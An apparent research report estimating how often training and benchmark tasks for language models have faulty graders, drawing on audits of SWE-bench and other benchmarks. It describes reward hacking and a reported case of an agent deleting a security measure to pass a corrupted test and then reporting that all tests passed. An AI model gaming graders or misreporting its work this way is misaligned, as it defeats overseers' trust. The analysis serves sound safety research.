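# Estimating flaws in private reinforcement-learning environments from audits of public benchmarks

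## What is being compared, and what counts as a flaw

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it in the later stages of building large language models, on large collections of tasks in coding, mathematics and office work. They build some of these tasks in-house, buy others from specialised companies, and keep most private. Public benchmarks are sets of similar tasks that anyone can download and that researchers use to compare finished models.

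Audits of public coding benchmarks have reported that a large share of the tasks have faulty instructions or faulty scoring, and developers have found faults in their private collections too. Outsiders cannot count the faults in private collections, so the question is what they can reasonably conclude about them from the public audits.

### How a task becomes a lesson

A task is one instruction to a model together with a grader, which determines how much reward an attempt receives. The grader can be a set of tests, a program, or another model. The environment is the setting in which the model acts, including its files, tools, simulated applications and rules. Barber and Denain interviewed people at AI labs and at companies that sell environments, and found that the same material can be used for training or benchmarking. However, an employee of one vendor said that requests for training were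 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

In a small invented task, the function `slugify` in `slug.py` turns an article's title into the last part of its web address, but it crashes when the title is empty. The model is instructed to make the function return an empty string in that case and to change only `slug.py`. The grader runs two tests that the model cannot see. One checks that an empty title returns an empty string, and the other checks that "Hello World" returns "hello-world".

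*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes how Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training algorithm, handles such a task. The model makes a group of rollouts, each a complete attempt at the task, and the grader gives each rollout a reward, here 1 or 0. The algorithm calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then updates the model's weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

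Suppose a third test calls `slugify` with no title (`None` in Python) and expects an empty string, a case the instruction doesn't cover. Of eight rollouts from the model, two are wrong and six follow the instruction. Only two of those six happen to handle the missing title as well, so the grader accepts two of the eight.

On a benchmark, this gives a score of 25% when the true figure is 75%. The model is unchanged, and anyone who finds the bad test can correct the score. In training, the two accepted rollouts get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the update pushes down four correct solutions as hard as the two wrong ones. The model learns something like "guard against inputs nobody mentioned". This lesson is mild, but fixing the test afterwards does not remove it from the weights.

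### Four kinds of flaw

The `None` test causes a false rejection, which is when a grader rejects a correct solution, usually because the grader requires something the instruction never stated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives real cases from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on bug reports in open-source Python projects. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a valid solution that uses a different name fails with an import error. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

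False acceptance is the opposite error: the grader rewards an incorrect or incomplete solution. If the `slugify` grader had only the empty-title test, a rollout that made the function return an empty string for every title would earn full reward. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, turned this into something one can measure. A language model writes deliberately wrong patches for a task, the task's own tests run on each patch, and the task counts as hackable if at least one wrong patch passes. The word comes from reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting the grader or the environment instead of doing the task as intended. (Much of the research literature calls false acceptances "false positives" and false rejections "false negatives".)

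Which of these errors dominates depends partly on the type of grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that, in mathematics, rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, which deprives the model of learning signal, while language models acting as judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

Some tasks are impossible or contradictory. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) calls a coding task "conflicted" when no implementation can satisfy both its description and its tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such tasks deliberately by having a language model either change one test, so that, for example, a function that should return 4 must return 5, or add a test that contradicts an existing one. Contradictions also occur naturally, and Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 of these from recent GitHub repositories.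 A task is impossible in a weaker sense when a solution exists but the instruction forbids the only way to reach it.

The fourth kind of flaw is in the software around the task. Even when the instruction and tests are fine, a tool may return stale data, a time limit may cut off a good rollout, or files from one rollout may survive into the next. Auriel W, in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, describes a simulated customer database that returns records several minutes old. The model makes sensible decisions based on the old records, loses reward for them, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. OpenAI's audit mentions another example from the original SWE-bench, where tests could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version.

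Auditors classify flaws slightly differently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the later benchmark SWE-bench Pro, has categories for overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, both of which lead to false rejection. It labels weak tests "low-coverage" and has another category for misleading prompts, some of which contradict the tests. The human reviewers often gave one task several labels, so the category counts may not add up to the number of flawed tasks.

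### When the reward contradicts the instruction

The `slugify` instruction forbids changing any file except `slug.py`. Suppose the hidden tests also check that the article's page, whose code is in `page.py`, omits its link when the address is empty. No edit to `slug.py` can make that check pass. If all eight rollouts follow the instruction, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If one edits `page.py` anyway and passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. That is the largest advantage possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1.

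So a task that cannot be solved within the rules has no effect on training until a rollout breaks them, and after that it rewards only rule-breaking. With an ordinary false acceptance, honest solutions can earn the reward too. This difference is the main reason to care about the share of flawed tasks in training when the concern is whether models follow instructions.

Biyani and Dvijotham describe one such breach. A task asked an agent to preserve a security measure that resets a user's session identifier to stop attackers from taking over the session. A deliberately corrupted test was incompatible with that measure, and the agent deleted the measure and reported that all tests passed. Because the experiment used altered tasks, it doesn't show how often training leads to the same behavior. One developer, Anthropic, says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that training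 environments which are open to cheating, or impossible without it, have proved "disproportionately large contributors to misaligned behavior". Anthropic also advises outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before running it, since agents that face an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it and may go beyond the intended scope.

The flaw rate is the share of tasks or environments with a defect that can make the reward wrong. It differs from the conflict rate, which is the share of tasks on which a rollout earns more reward, on average, by breaking its instructions than by following them. The `None` test counts toward the flaw rate but not the conflict rate, because it rewards extra caution about odd inputs, which no instruction forbade.

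Many flaws probably do little more than slow training. Rad and colleagues describe a grader by two error rates, the probability that it rejects a correct solution and the probability that it accepts a wrong one, and subtract both from 1 to get a single number, J. With 30% false rejections and 10% false acceptances, J is 0.6. Their analysis predicts that when J is above zero, the model being trained still improves, but grading errors slow it down. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In their experiments with a small model on Python tasks, where they added artificial errors to the rewards, the turning point was also at zero.

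The model assumes that errors are random among correct solutions and among wrong ones, but real graders err in patterns. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In one of the surveyed experiments, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. In another, Egashira and colleagues built a grader that accepted wrong answers whenever they contained the word "python". The model being trained learned to exploit this, and its true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

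These results justify some confidence that a high flaw rate need not ruin a training run, but the evidence is limited. Another model in the study by Lv and colleagues collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on graders for agents that act over many steps, the setting of most concern here. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, disputes that broken environments merely add noise, arguing that models learn wrong things from them and developers then have to throw the material away. This is a practitioner's account without a measured rate, but the stale database shows how a fault that involves no cheating can still teach a consistent wrong habit.

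The conflict rate can also include tasks that an audit would pass as sound. Suppose the `slugify` tests check the code's behaviour perfectly but do not check whether the rollout changed other files. On a harder task with tests like these, where rewriting half the project is easier than making the narrow fix requested, a model would earn more reward by ignoring the limit on what it may change. An auditor who only compares the tests with the described behaviour would find nothing wrong. An audit's headline flaw rate is therefore neither an estimate of the conflict rate nor a safe upper bound on it.

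### Four ways of counting

Even with the definition of a flaw settled, a percentage is ambiguous unless it specifies whether it counts environments or tasks. According to Barber and Denain, an environment that imitates an application such as a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one, and people in the industry use "environment" and "task" inconsistently.

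A hypothetical training mix (the set of environments in a training run, with the weight each receives) has ten environments. Nine are sound and have 20 tasks each. The tenth is a spreadsheet clone with 270 tasks, all affected by a bug in their shared grader. The developer runs 12 rollouts per task in the sound environments and 8 per task in the spreadsheet clone, which is slow. Only tasks with mixed results, where some rollouts are accepted and some rejected, change the model's weights. Results are mixed on two thirds of the tasks in the sound environments and one third of the spreadsheet tasks.

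| Unit counted | In the flawed environment | In all ten | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Tasks | 270 | 450 | 60% |
| Rollouts | 2,160 | 4,320 | 50% |
| Rollouts in groups that move the weights | 720 | 2,160 | 33% |

These numbers are all invented, and the last row only roughly approximates weight in the update, which also depends on the size of each advantage and on details of the algorithm. The share of environments with a defect can also be higher than the share of tasks with one. If the bug affected only one spreadsheet task, 10% of environments would still have a defect, but only 0.2% of tasks would. A flawed task can still give most of its rollouts the right reward. For example, a grader with a missing test scores most solutions correctly if few of them would fail that test.

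Published figures use different units and denominators. The public audits count tasks, sometimes only within a subset. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified examined only tasks that one of its models did not consistently solve. Anthropic counted environments when it disclosed that it had flagged over 10% of its production mix. The most informative number for judging what a model has learned about obeying instructions would be how much weight rollouts that earned reward while violating the instruction had in the training update. Neither kind of figure provides this.

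Estimating that number from a public audit requires changing the unit, moving from flaws to conflicts, and moving from the public collection to private ones. Given the right data, the first two steps are largely matters of arithmetic and definition. The third is harder because SWE-bench Verified was not sampled from any developer's training mix. Its flaw rate is evidence about private collections only to the extent that the same causes of error affect both.

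## What the public audits counted

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found flaws in 59.4% of them. It had picked those 138 because one of its models had trouble with them. Most of the other published figures carry a similar condition, so comparing them requires a common denominator.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already cleaned the benchmark once. In 2024 it had expert software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500. For the February 2026 audit, it selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they flagged. A task counted as flawed if its tests or description made it extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person.

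OpenAI's percentages work out to 82 flawed tasks out of 138. In 49 of them (35.5%), the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that the description didn't give. In 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide and checked for functions nobody had asked for. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The `get_annotation` task is one of the narrow ones. It comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task description requires only that pylint's diagram generator read type hints. The import error stops the whole test file from loading, so the solution fails every test in it, even if its diagrams are correct.

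If OpenAI's verdicts are right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed. The true rate depends on the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not audit. If a share *u* of those are flawed, the rate for the whole benchmark is 16.4% + 72.4% × *u*. Assuming *u* is 10% gives a rate of 23.6%, and assuming it is 20% gives 30.9%.

The rate would reach 59.4% only if the tasks o3 solved reliably had flaws as often as the ones it struggled with. That is unlikely, because a test that rejects correct solutions makes a model fail, and the audit selected tasks based on o3's failures. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in a different collection of tasks. Among tasks that a small model never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct solutions, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

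There is also reason to think *u* is above zero. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, another of its models, had solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible. In one, a solution needs a parameter called `edit_only` to pass the tests, though the description doesn't explicitly require it. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web framework the task involves. If o3 had memorized similar details, some tasks with unfair tests would have looked easy and stayed out of the audit.

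A sample of tasks that a model fails will tend to miss lenient tests, because a grader that accepts wrong solutions makes a task easier to pass. OpenAI's two main categories for this benchmark both describe false rejection. The 16.4% is therefore close to a floor for false rejection alone.

### SWE-bench Pro

For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI started with all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and some models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of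 the benchmark.

These percentages are already shares of the whole benchmark, so they need no conversion. But the 445 tasks that the filter passed got no deeper review, so both figures are also lower bounds, provided the verdicts are right. OpenAI puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one of them, a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary whose description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two.

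The reviewers examined the same 286 tasks, so the gap of 49 between their totals comes from judgement alone. They differed most about tests that check too little. Low coverage was the engineers' most common label, applied to 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), while the agents and the researcher applied it to 4.1% (about 30). An independent auditor who reviewed 100 tasks with help from Anthropic's Claude, drawing them at random without prior filtering, also found lenient tests common.

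The benchmark's maintainers then did their own review. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). That is about twice OpenAI's rate, mostly because the maintainers counted more kinds of problems as needing repair. For 247 of the 480, the main defect was in the grading setup or the software environment. In 223 of those, the only task-specific change was to a grading file, such as narrowing a script so that it no longer ran the entire project's tests. Running all the tests had caused timeouts and memory failures on some tasks, which can leave a correct solution unrewarded. However, a change to a grading script doesn't show that the old script ever gave a wrong reward on that task.

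Without those 247 tasks, and without 21 that Dan and colleagues list as miscellaneous, 212 remain:

- 141 had tests with requirements that the instruction never stated.
- 34 had insufficient tests.
- 22 had instructions that gave away part of the solution or the tests.
- 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests.

That is 29.0% of the benchmark, very near OpenAI's estimate. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because two reviews can reach the same total by flagging different tasks. Dan and colleagues first ran two audits with AI agents, which flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers checked every flag. The confirmed flags led to 33 corrections to instructions that left out or contradicted something the tests enforced. A final review of the whole set then added 96 more corrections of that kind. OpenAI's 445 unflagged tasks therefore can't be assumed to be clean.

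The engineers also rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, most often because a supposed leak of the solution was not one. A raw count of flags from an automated audit can therefore include false flags and also miss real flaws.

Some flaws only show up when a strong model writes a reasonable solution. One of the two agent audits was based only on reading the task files, without running anything. The other examined failed runs by capable models and found 39 flawed tasks that the first had missed. In one of these tasks, the model was told to use a folder's name if an application's own name was unreadable. Two of the four model setups followed this instruction and reported `Sample.app`, but the test rejected it because the reference solution drops the `.app`.

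### A public training set

Unlike the benchmarks above, SWE-Gym is a public set of 2,438 coding tasks for training, so its purpose is closer to that of the private collections. Each task in SWE-Gym and similar training sets passed a check that the original code fails the tests and the reference solution passes them. This check can't detect tests that reject other correct solutions.

Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates and unusable tasks and judged the tests of the remaining 2,001. They had two families of AI models, Claude and GPT, read each check within the tests and flag any that might reject a correct solution. For every flagged check, a model wrote an alternative solution that followed the description but differed from the reference solution in the detail the check tested. If the tests rejected that solution and it was a reasonable reading of the description, they counted the task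 as flawed. They found 1,091 flawed tasks, or 54.5%. Both model families upheld the verdict for 963 of these, or 48.1% of the 2,001.

A model judged whether each reading was reasonable, and the human checks of its judgments were small. Two of the paper's authors reviewed 45 flagged checks without seeing the verdicts, and in 33 cases both agreed that the description and the code left the detail open. Scaling the 54.5% down by that fraction gives about 40%. This adjustment is crude because it applies a result about single checks to whole tasks. The estimate is close to an independent count from PAIChecker, an earlier study, in which human annotators marked 726 of 1,875 SWE-Gym tasks (39%) because the tests or the patch went beyond the issue. The audit seems to have missed few flawed tasks, since a random sample of 79 cleared tasks contained two.

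Roughly 40 to 55% of SWE-Gym's tasks can reject a correct solution. This is far above the 16.4% lower bound for SWE-bench Verified, but the two audits used different thresholds. OpenAI's engineers looked for tasks that were close to impossible, while Zhang and colleagues looked for tasks that would reject at least one reasonable solution. Many tasks of the second kind still accept most solutions.

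### Searching for wrong answers that pass

Rajan tested only for false acceptance. At least one deliberately wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.6%). On R2E-Gym, another public training set, Rajan drew 20 tasks at random and got usable results on 16. A wrong patch passed on four of those 16 (25%).

These samples are small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a share estimated from a small sample, is about 18 to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and about 10 to 50% for R2E-Gym. These intervals cover only random sampling error. The 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 source projects, and the interval doesn't account for how the other ten differ.

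Even the low end of the range for SWE-bench Verified is well above the 4.1% and 9.4% that OpenAI's reviewers gave for low coverage on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarks differ, but a large part of the gap probably comes from how people checked the tests. To find weak tests by reading them, a reviewer must think of a specific wrong program and then work out that none of the tests would catch it. In one SWE-bench Pro task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the tests for a new cache, a store that keeps data for quick reuse, covered only what happens after errors. A cache that never saved or returned anything would pass, but someone skimming the file could miss this because it was full of tests about the cache.

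A search produces a wrong program and checks it automatically. It needs only one success per task, so more attempts can raise the rate but not lower it. After one round, Rajan had succeeded on nine SWE-bench Verified tasks (18.4%), and two more rounds brought the count to 14. The R2E-Gym search had only one round, so its 25% is best compared with the 18.4%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) put much more effort into all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and strengthened the tests of 50.2% of them. *Veritas* (2026), which also ran wrong solutions against official graders, found that 36 of 106 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark gave full marks to an incomplete solution, as did 6 of 66 in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Writing checks by hand for each DeepSWE task evidently did not remove the problem. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis adopted DeepSWE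 as a replacement for SWE-bench Pro.

Evidence from ordinary attempts to solve the tasks suggests that weak tests matter fairly often in training, and not only when a search turns up contrived patches. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. Zhang and colleagues examined the patches that a small model produced on 512 SWE-Gym tasks that had passed their audit for false rejection. Of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests, 26.1% were wrong, and these came from 224 of the tasks (44%). That count includes only patches that break something that used to work, so it leaves out incomplete fixes. However, when two authors checked 15 of the supposedly wrong patches by hand, one agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed that 12 were.

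Strengthened tests can also be wrong, because a new test may reject correct solutions. In Rajan's own repair experiment, most of the tests that a model wrote failed on the reference solution. The 50.2% is best read as the share of tasks where a determined search found the tests inadequate. It is weak evidence of how many rollouts on those tasks would earn an undeserved reward.

### How firm is the 14-point gap?

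Rajan also tried to measure whether real models benefit from weak tests, using 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For each submission, Rajan compared the pass rate on the 14 tasks whose tests accept wrong patches with the pass rate on the other 35, within difficulty bands assigned by human developers. The pass rate averaged 14.14 percentage points higher on the weakly tested tasks, with a 95% interval from 11.80 to 16.48. Without the difficulty bands the gap was 25.64 points, so allowing for the weakly tested tasks being easier removed nearly half of it.

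The interval is much too narrow because Rajan's formula treats the 134 submissions as independent experiments. Half the interval's width is 2.34 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.2. Averaging 134 independent experiments divides the error by the square root of 134, or about 11.6, so a single submission must have a standard error of roughly 13.8 points. That is plausible for a comparison between 14 tasks and 35.

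But the submissions are not independent, because all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 weak tasks happen to be easier for a reason unrelated to their tests, and the human ratings don't capture it, all 134 submissions would show a gap. Adding more submissions would average out differences between models but would not remove this difference between tasks.

How much to widen the interval depends on how much of the variation in results comes from the tasks. Dan and colleagues measured this for three models, each in three software setups, on 642 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. Assuming the 32% also holds for Rajan's data, the part of the error that never averages out would be 13.8 × √0.32, or about 7.8 points. The 95% interval would then run from about −1 to 29.

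This calculation is rough. The difficulty bands should remove some of the variation between tasks, which would narrow the interval, but the task share on SWE-bench Verified could be larger than 32%, which would widen it. In Rajan's results, the submissions' errors do appear to be correlated. With independent errors of about 13.8 points, roughly 113 of the 134 submissions should have had a positive gap, and 123 did. Rajan also reports no more disagreement between submissions than chance would produce and takes this as a sign that the effect is uniform, but sharing 49 tasks would produce the same agreement. The gap probably exists, given what *SWE-ABS* found about patches from real agents, but this analysis doesn't establish its size or firmly rule out zero.

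### Outside ordinary coding benchmarks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks for models to carry out on the command line, only some of which involve programming. Its builders reviewed it unusually thoroughly before release. According to the LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours on each task, and an AI agent tried to cheat on all of them. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found defects in 28 tasks (31.5%) by combining earlier public reports with a new audit by AI agents and the maintainers.

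In 16 of the 28 flawed tasks, the instruction and the grader disagreed. One grader, for example, required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction didn't mention. Eight tasks had too little memory, time or other resources. Twelve had what Buchanan and colleagues call drift, meaning that something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. Some tasks had more than one problem, and the counts here are converted from percentages. A task that drifted may have been sound when it was released, but even excluding every task with drift, at least 16 of the 89 tasks (18%) had another kind of defect. Drift still belongs in the flaw rate for training, because a model practises on the task as it is that day. The amount of drift depends on a collection's age and on how much its tasks rely on things outside them.

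The LessWrong post's author had earlier audited the same 89 tasks only for weak tests. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 15 tasks a low rating for test coverage. The author judged two of these false alarms and didn't feel qualified to assess three, which leaves 10 confirmed cases, or 11% of the 89. In one, the reference solution breaks the instruction by accepting certain malformed internet addresses but still passes the tests. Some of these 10 tasks may also be among the 28, so the two counts can't simply be added.

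Even a mathematics benchmark, where each answer is either right or wrong, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research institute Epoch AI. A model submits a short program that returns an answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of problems.

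The changelog confirms that the set had 350 problems before any were removed. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, so 147 had errors. The review covered the full set, so there is no sampling error to correct for. It's less clear how many of the errors would have changed a grade, because the May notice was about fatal errors and the June figure covers errors in general. FrontierMath is relevant to private training collections because all but 12 of its problems are private too. Its error rate was not low, despite expert authors, expert vetting and secrecy.

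Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. More than 1,000 specialists contributed to it, for $500,000 in prizes. *every benchmark is broken* quotes a finding by FutureHouse, a research organisation, that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

The broadest survey is by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. They had Claude Opus 4.7 read 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and label an issue as major if it made the task unsolvable. It found major issues in 25.7% of tasks, but the rate varied a great deal by field:

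| Field | Tasks | With a major issue |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Tool use and other agent tasks | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

Coding has one of the lowest flaw rates here. If the pattern is real, applying a coding rate to a training mix with a lot of office work will probably give too low an estimate. Wang and colleagues suggest that fields with complicated environments and grading leave more room for unstated assumptions. In their data, faults in the environment itself are almost absent from mathematics and more common in agent tasks and professional work. There is less evidence on computer use. *every benchmark is broken* mentions Epoch AI's finding that success on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, often depends on how a model interprets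 ambiguous instructions, but that finding does not include a rate.

The rates in this survey are less reliable than the pattern. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, and at least partly with 91%, so some of the flags are wrong. The auditor also missed problems when it only read the benchmarks. It found more major issues on nearly every benchmark Wang and colleagues tried when they let it see records of actual runs, but even then it recovered only 14 of 21 problems that Terminal-Bench 2.0's maintainers had fixed independently. The 14.1% rate for coding is far below the rate Zhang and colleagues found by going through tests one check at a time and running alternative solutions. Differences between the benchmarks explain part of the gap, but an audit's rate also depends on how thoroughly the auditor looked.

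### The rates on a common footing

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark here with both a floor for false rejection and a thorough search for false acceptance over the same 500 tasks. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, and *SWE-ABS* found 251. Taken at face value, these counts put the share of tasks with either kind of flaw between 50.2%, if all 82 are among the 251, and 66.6%, if none are. Both figures could rise if the remaining tasks were audited for false rejection. A majority of the tasks in a carefully screened benchmark could therefore count as flawed if a flaw means that the reward can ever be wrong. OpenAI's much stricter test, which counts only tasks that are nearly impossible, gives a floor of 16.4%.

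Percentages in the table are shares of all tasks in the selection unless otherwise noted in the rate column. "At least" marks rates from audits that did not fully review every task in the collection.

| Source and collection | Unit | Selection | Kind of flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Task | 138 of 500 that o3 did not solve consistently | Mostly false rejection | 59.4% of the 138; at least 16.4% of the 500 |
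| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | Task | 286 of 731 that a filter flagged | Both kinds, and misleading instructions | At least 27.4% (agents and a researcher) or 34.1% (engineers) of the 731 |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-bench Pro | Task | All 731 | Faults in instructions or tests | 29.0%; 66% with grading setup and miscellaneous changes |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Task | 2,001 usable tasks | False rejection | 54.5%; about 40% after a crude discount |
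| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Task | 512 tasks that passed the audit for false rejection | False acceptance in ordinary attempts | 44% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Passing patch | 1,854 patches on those 512 tasks | False acceptance | 26.1% of patches |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | Task | 49 from two of 12 projects | False acceptance, by search | 28.6% (interval 18 to 42%) |
| Rajan, R2E-Gym | Task | 16 usable of 20 random tasks | False acceptance, by search | 25% (interval 10 to 50%) |
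| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Task | All 500 | Tests that a search could strengthen | 50.2% |
| *Veritas*, DeepSWE | Task | 106 | False acceptance, by search | 34% |
| *Veritas*, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Task | 66 | False acceptance, by search | 9% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Task | All 89 | Mismatch, drift or resources | 31.5%; at least 18% without drift |
| *every benchmark is broken*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Task | All 89 | Weak tests, by reading | 11% confirmed |
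| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | Task | All 350 | Errors of any kind | 42% |
| Wang and colleagues, 168 benchmarks | Task | 34,285 | Major issues, by reading | 25.7%; 20.6% for tool use and agents |

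## Curation effort and scale on each side

Human reviewers had screened several of these collections before release, so some of the rates above describe the flaws that remained after careful checking. Private training tasks could have fewer flaws if developers check them more thoroughly than benchmark builders do, or more if developers acquire tasks faster than anyone can check them.

### Three reviewers per task

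SWE-bench Verified has the best-documented screening. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original SWE-bench. Each developer first had to pass a test built on 50 tasks that OpenAI engineers had labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how much the description left out and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either measure.

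One task with this problem comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The reported bug is that a function ignores its `copy` setting. To pass, a solution must issue a deprecation warning with the exact wording the project's programmers chose while discussing their own fix, but the model never sees that discussion.

The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems, which left about 539. It kept 500 of those, including as many of the hardest as possible.

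OpenAI says this process was probably overzealous, since one overcautious reviewer could get a sound task flagged. Such errors could greatly inflate the measured flaw rate. If each reviewer wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, independently of the others, and never missed a real flaw, three reviewers would together flag 27% of sound tasks, and a true flaw rate of 47% would produce the observed 61.1%. If each wrongly flagged one in five, the true rate would be 24%.

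Still, the flagged tasks did differ from the rest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the screened one. If the 500 tasks in the screened benchmark are typical of all those that passed screening, the model must have solved only about 8% of the discarded ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

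Even so, at least 82 nearly impossible tasks passed review, if the later audit was right. The reviewers didn't necessarily know the projects well, and a narrow test looks reasonable until someone thinks of a valid solution that fails it. The later auditors had an easier job because each task had more reviewers and they could use o3's failures as a guide.

The screening also had no rating for weak tests, which accept wrong solutions. Reviewers could only mention them in a free-text box. Because OpenAI never asked reviewers to look for weak tests systematically, the large number that *SWE-ABS* found in the same 500 tasks is little evidence of how well three reviewers can spot them.

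### What a private task costs

The best public source on private tasks is the interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. They interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs. Some labs build tasks with their own staff, and one founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Labs do this to avoid paying a vendor's margin, to keep their training priorities secret, and because they know some fields, such as AI research, better than any vendor.

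Several interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but that is rare. If labour costs $100 an hour, the usual price pays for 2 to 20 hours of writing and checking, or less after the vendor's profit. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, human review alone took about three hours per task. A private task priced near $200 therefore probably gets less human attention than a carefully reviewed benchmark task, while one priced near $2,000 could get much more.

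The interviewees did describe serious checking. One founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task against reward hacking. Another mentioned having a second person solve a task without seeing the answer, to make sure it is feasible. That would catch some of the false rejections that three readers missed in SWE-bench Verified, because writing a fresh solution tests the grader in a way that reading does not.

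But the same people called quality control the main obstacle to growth. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. Another said that the company's revenue was limited only by how many tasks it could produce at the required quality. Such vendors earn more for every task they pass, which tempts them to check less. Buyers can push back if they inspect deliveries. Their rejection rates would be useful here, but no lab or vendor appears to have published one. Even a published rate would need careful interpretation, because a lab that rejected 40% of deliveries might have strict inspectors or poor suppliers.

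### Does wasted compute pay for checking?

The economic case for clean private tasks comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They write for Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their argument is that a developer who spends thousands of dollars of compute on a task would be foolish to save a few hundred on making it. They estimate the compute like this:

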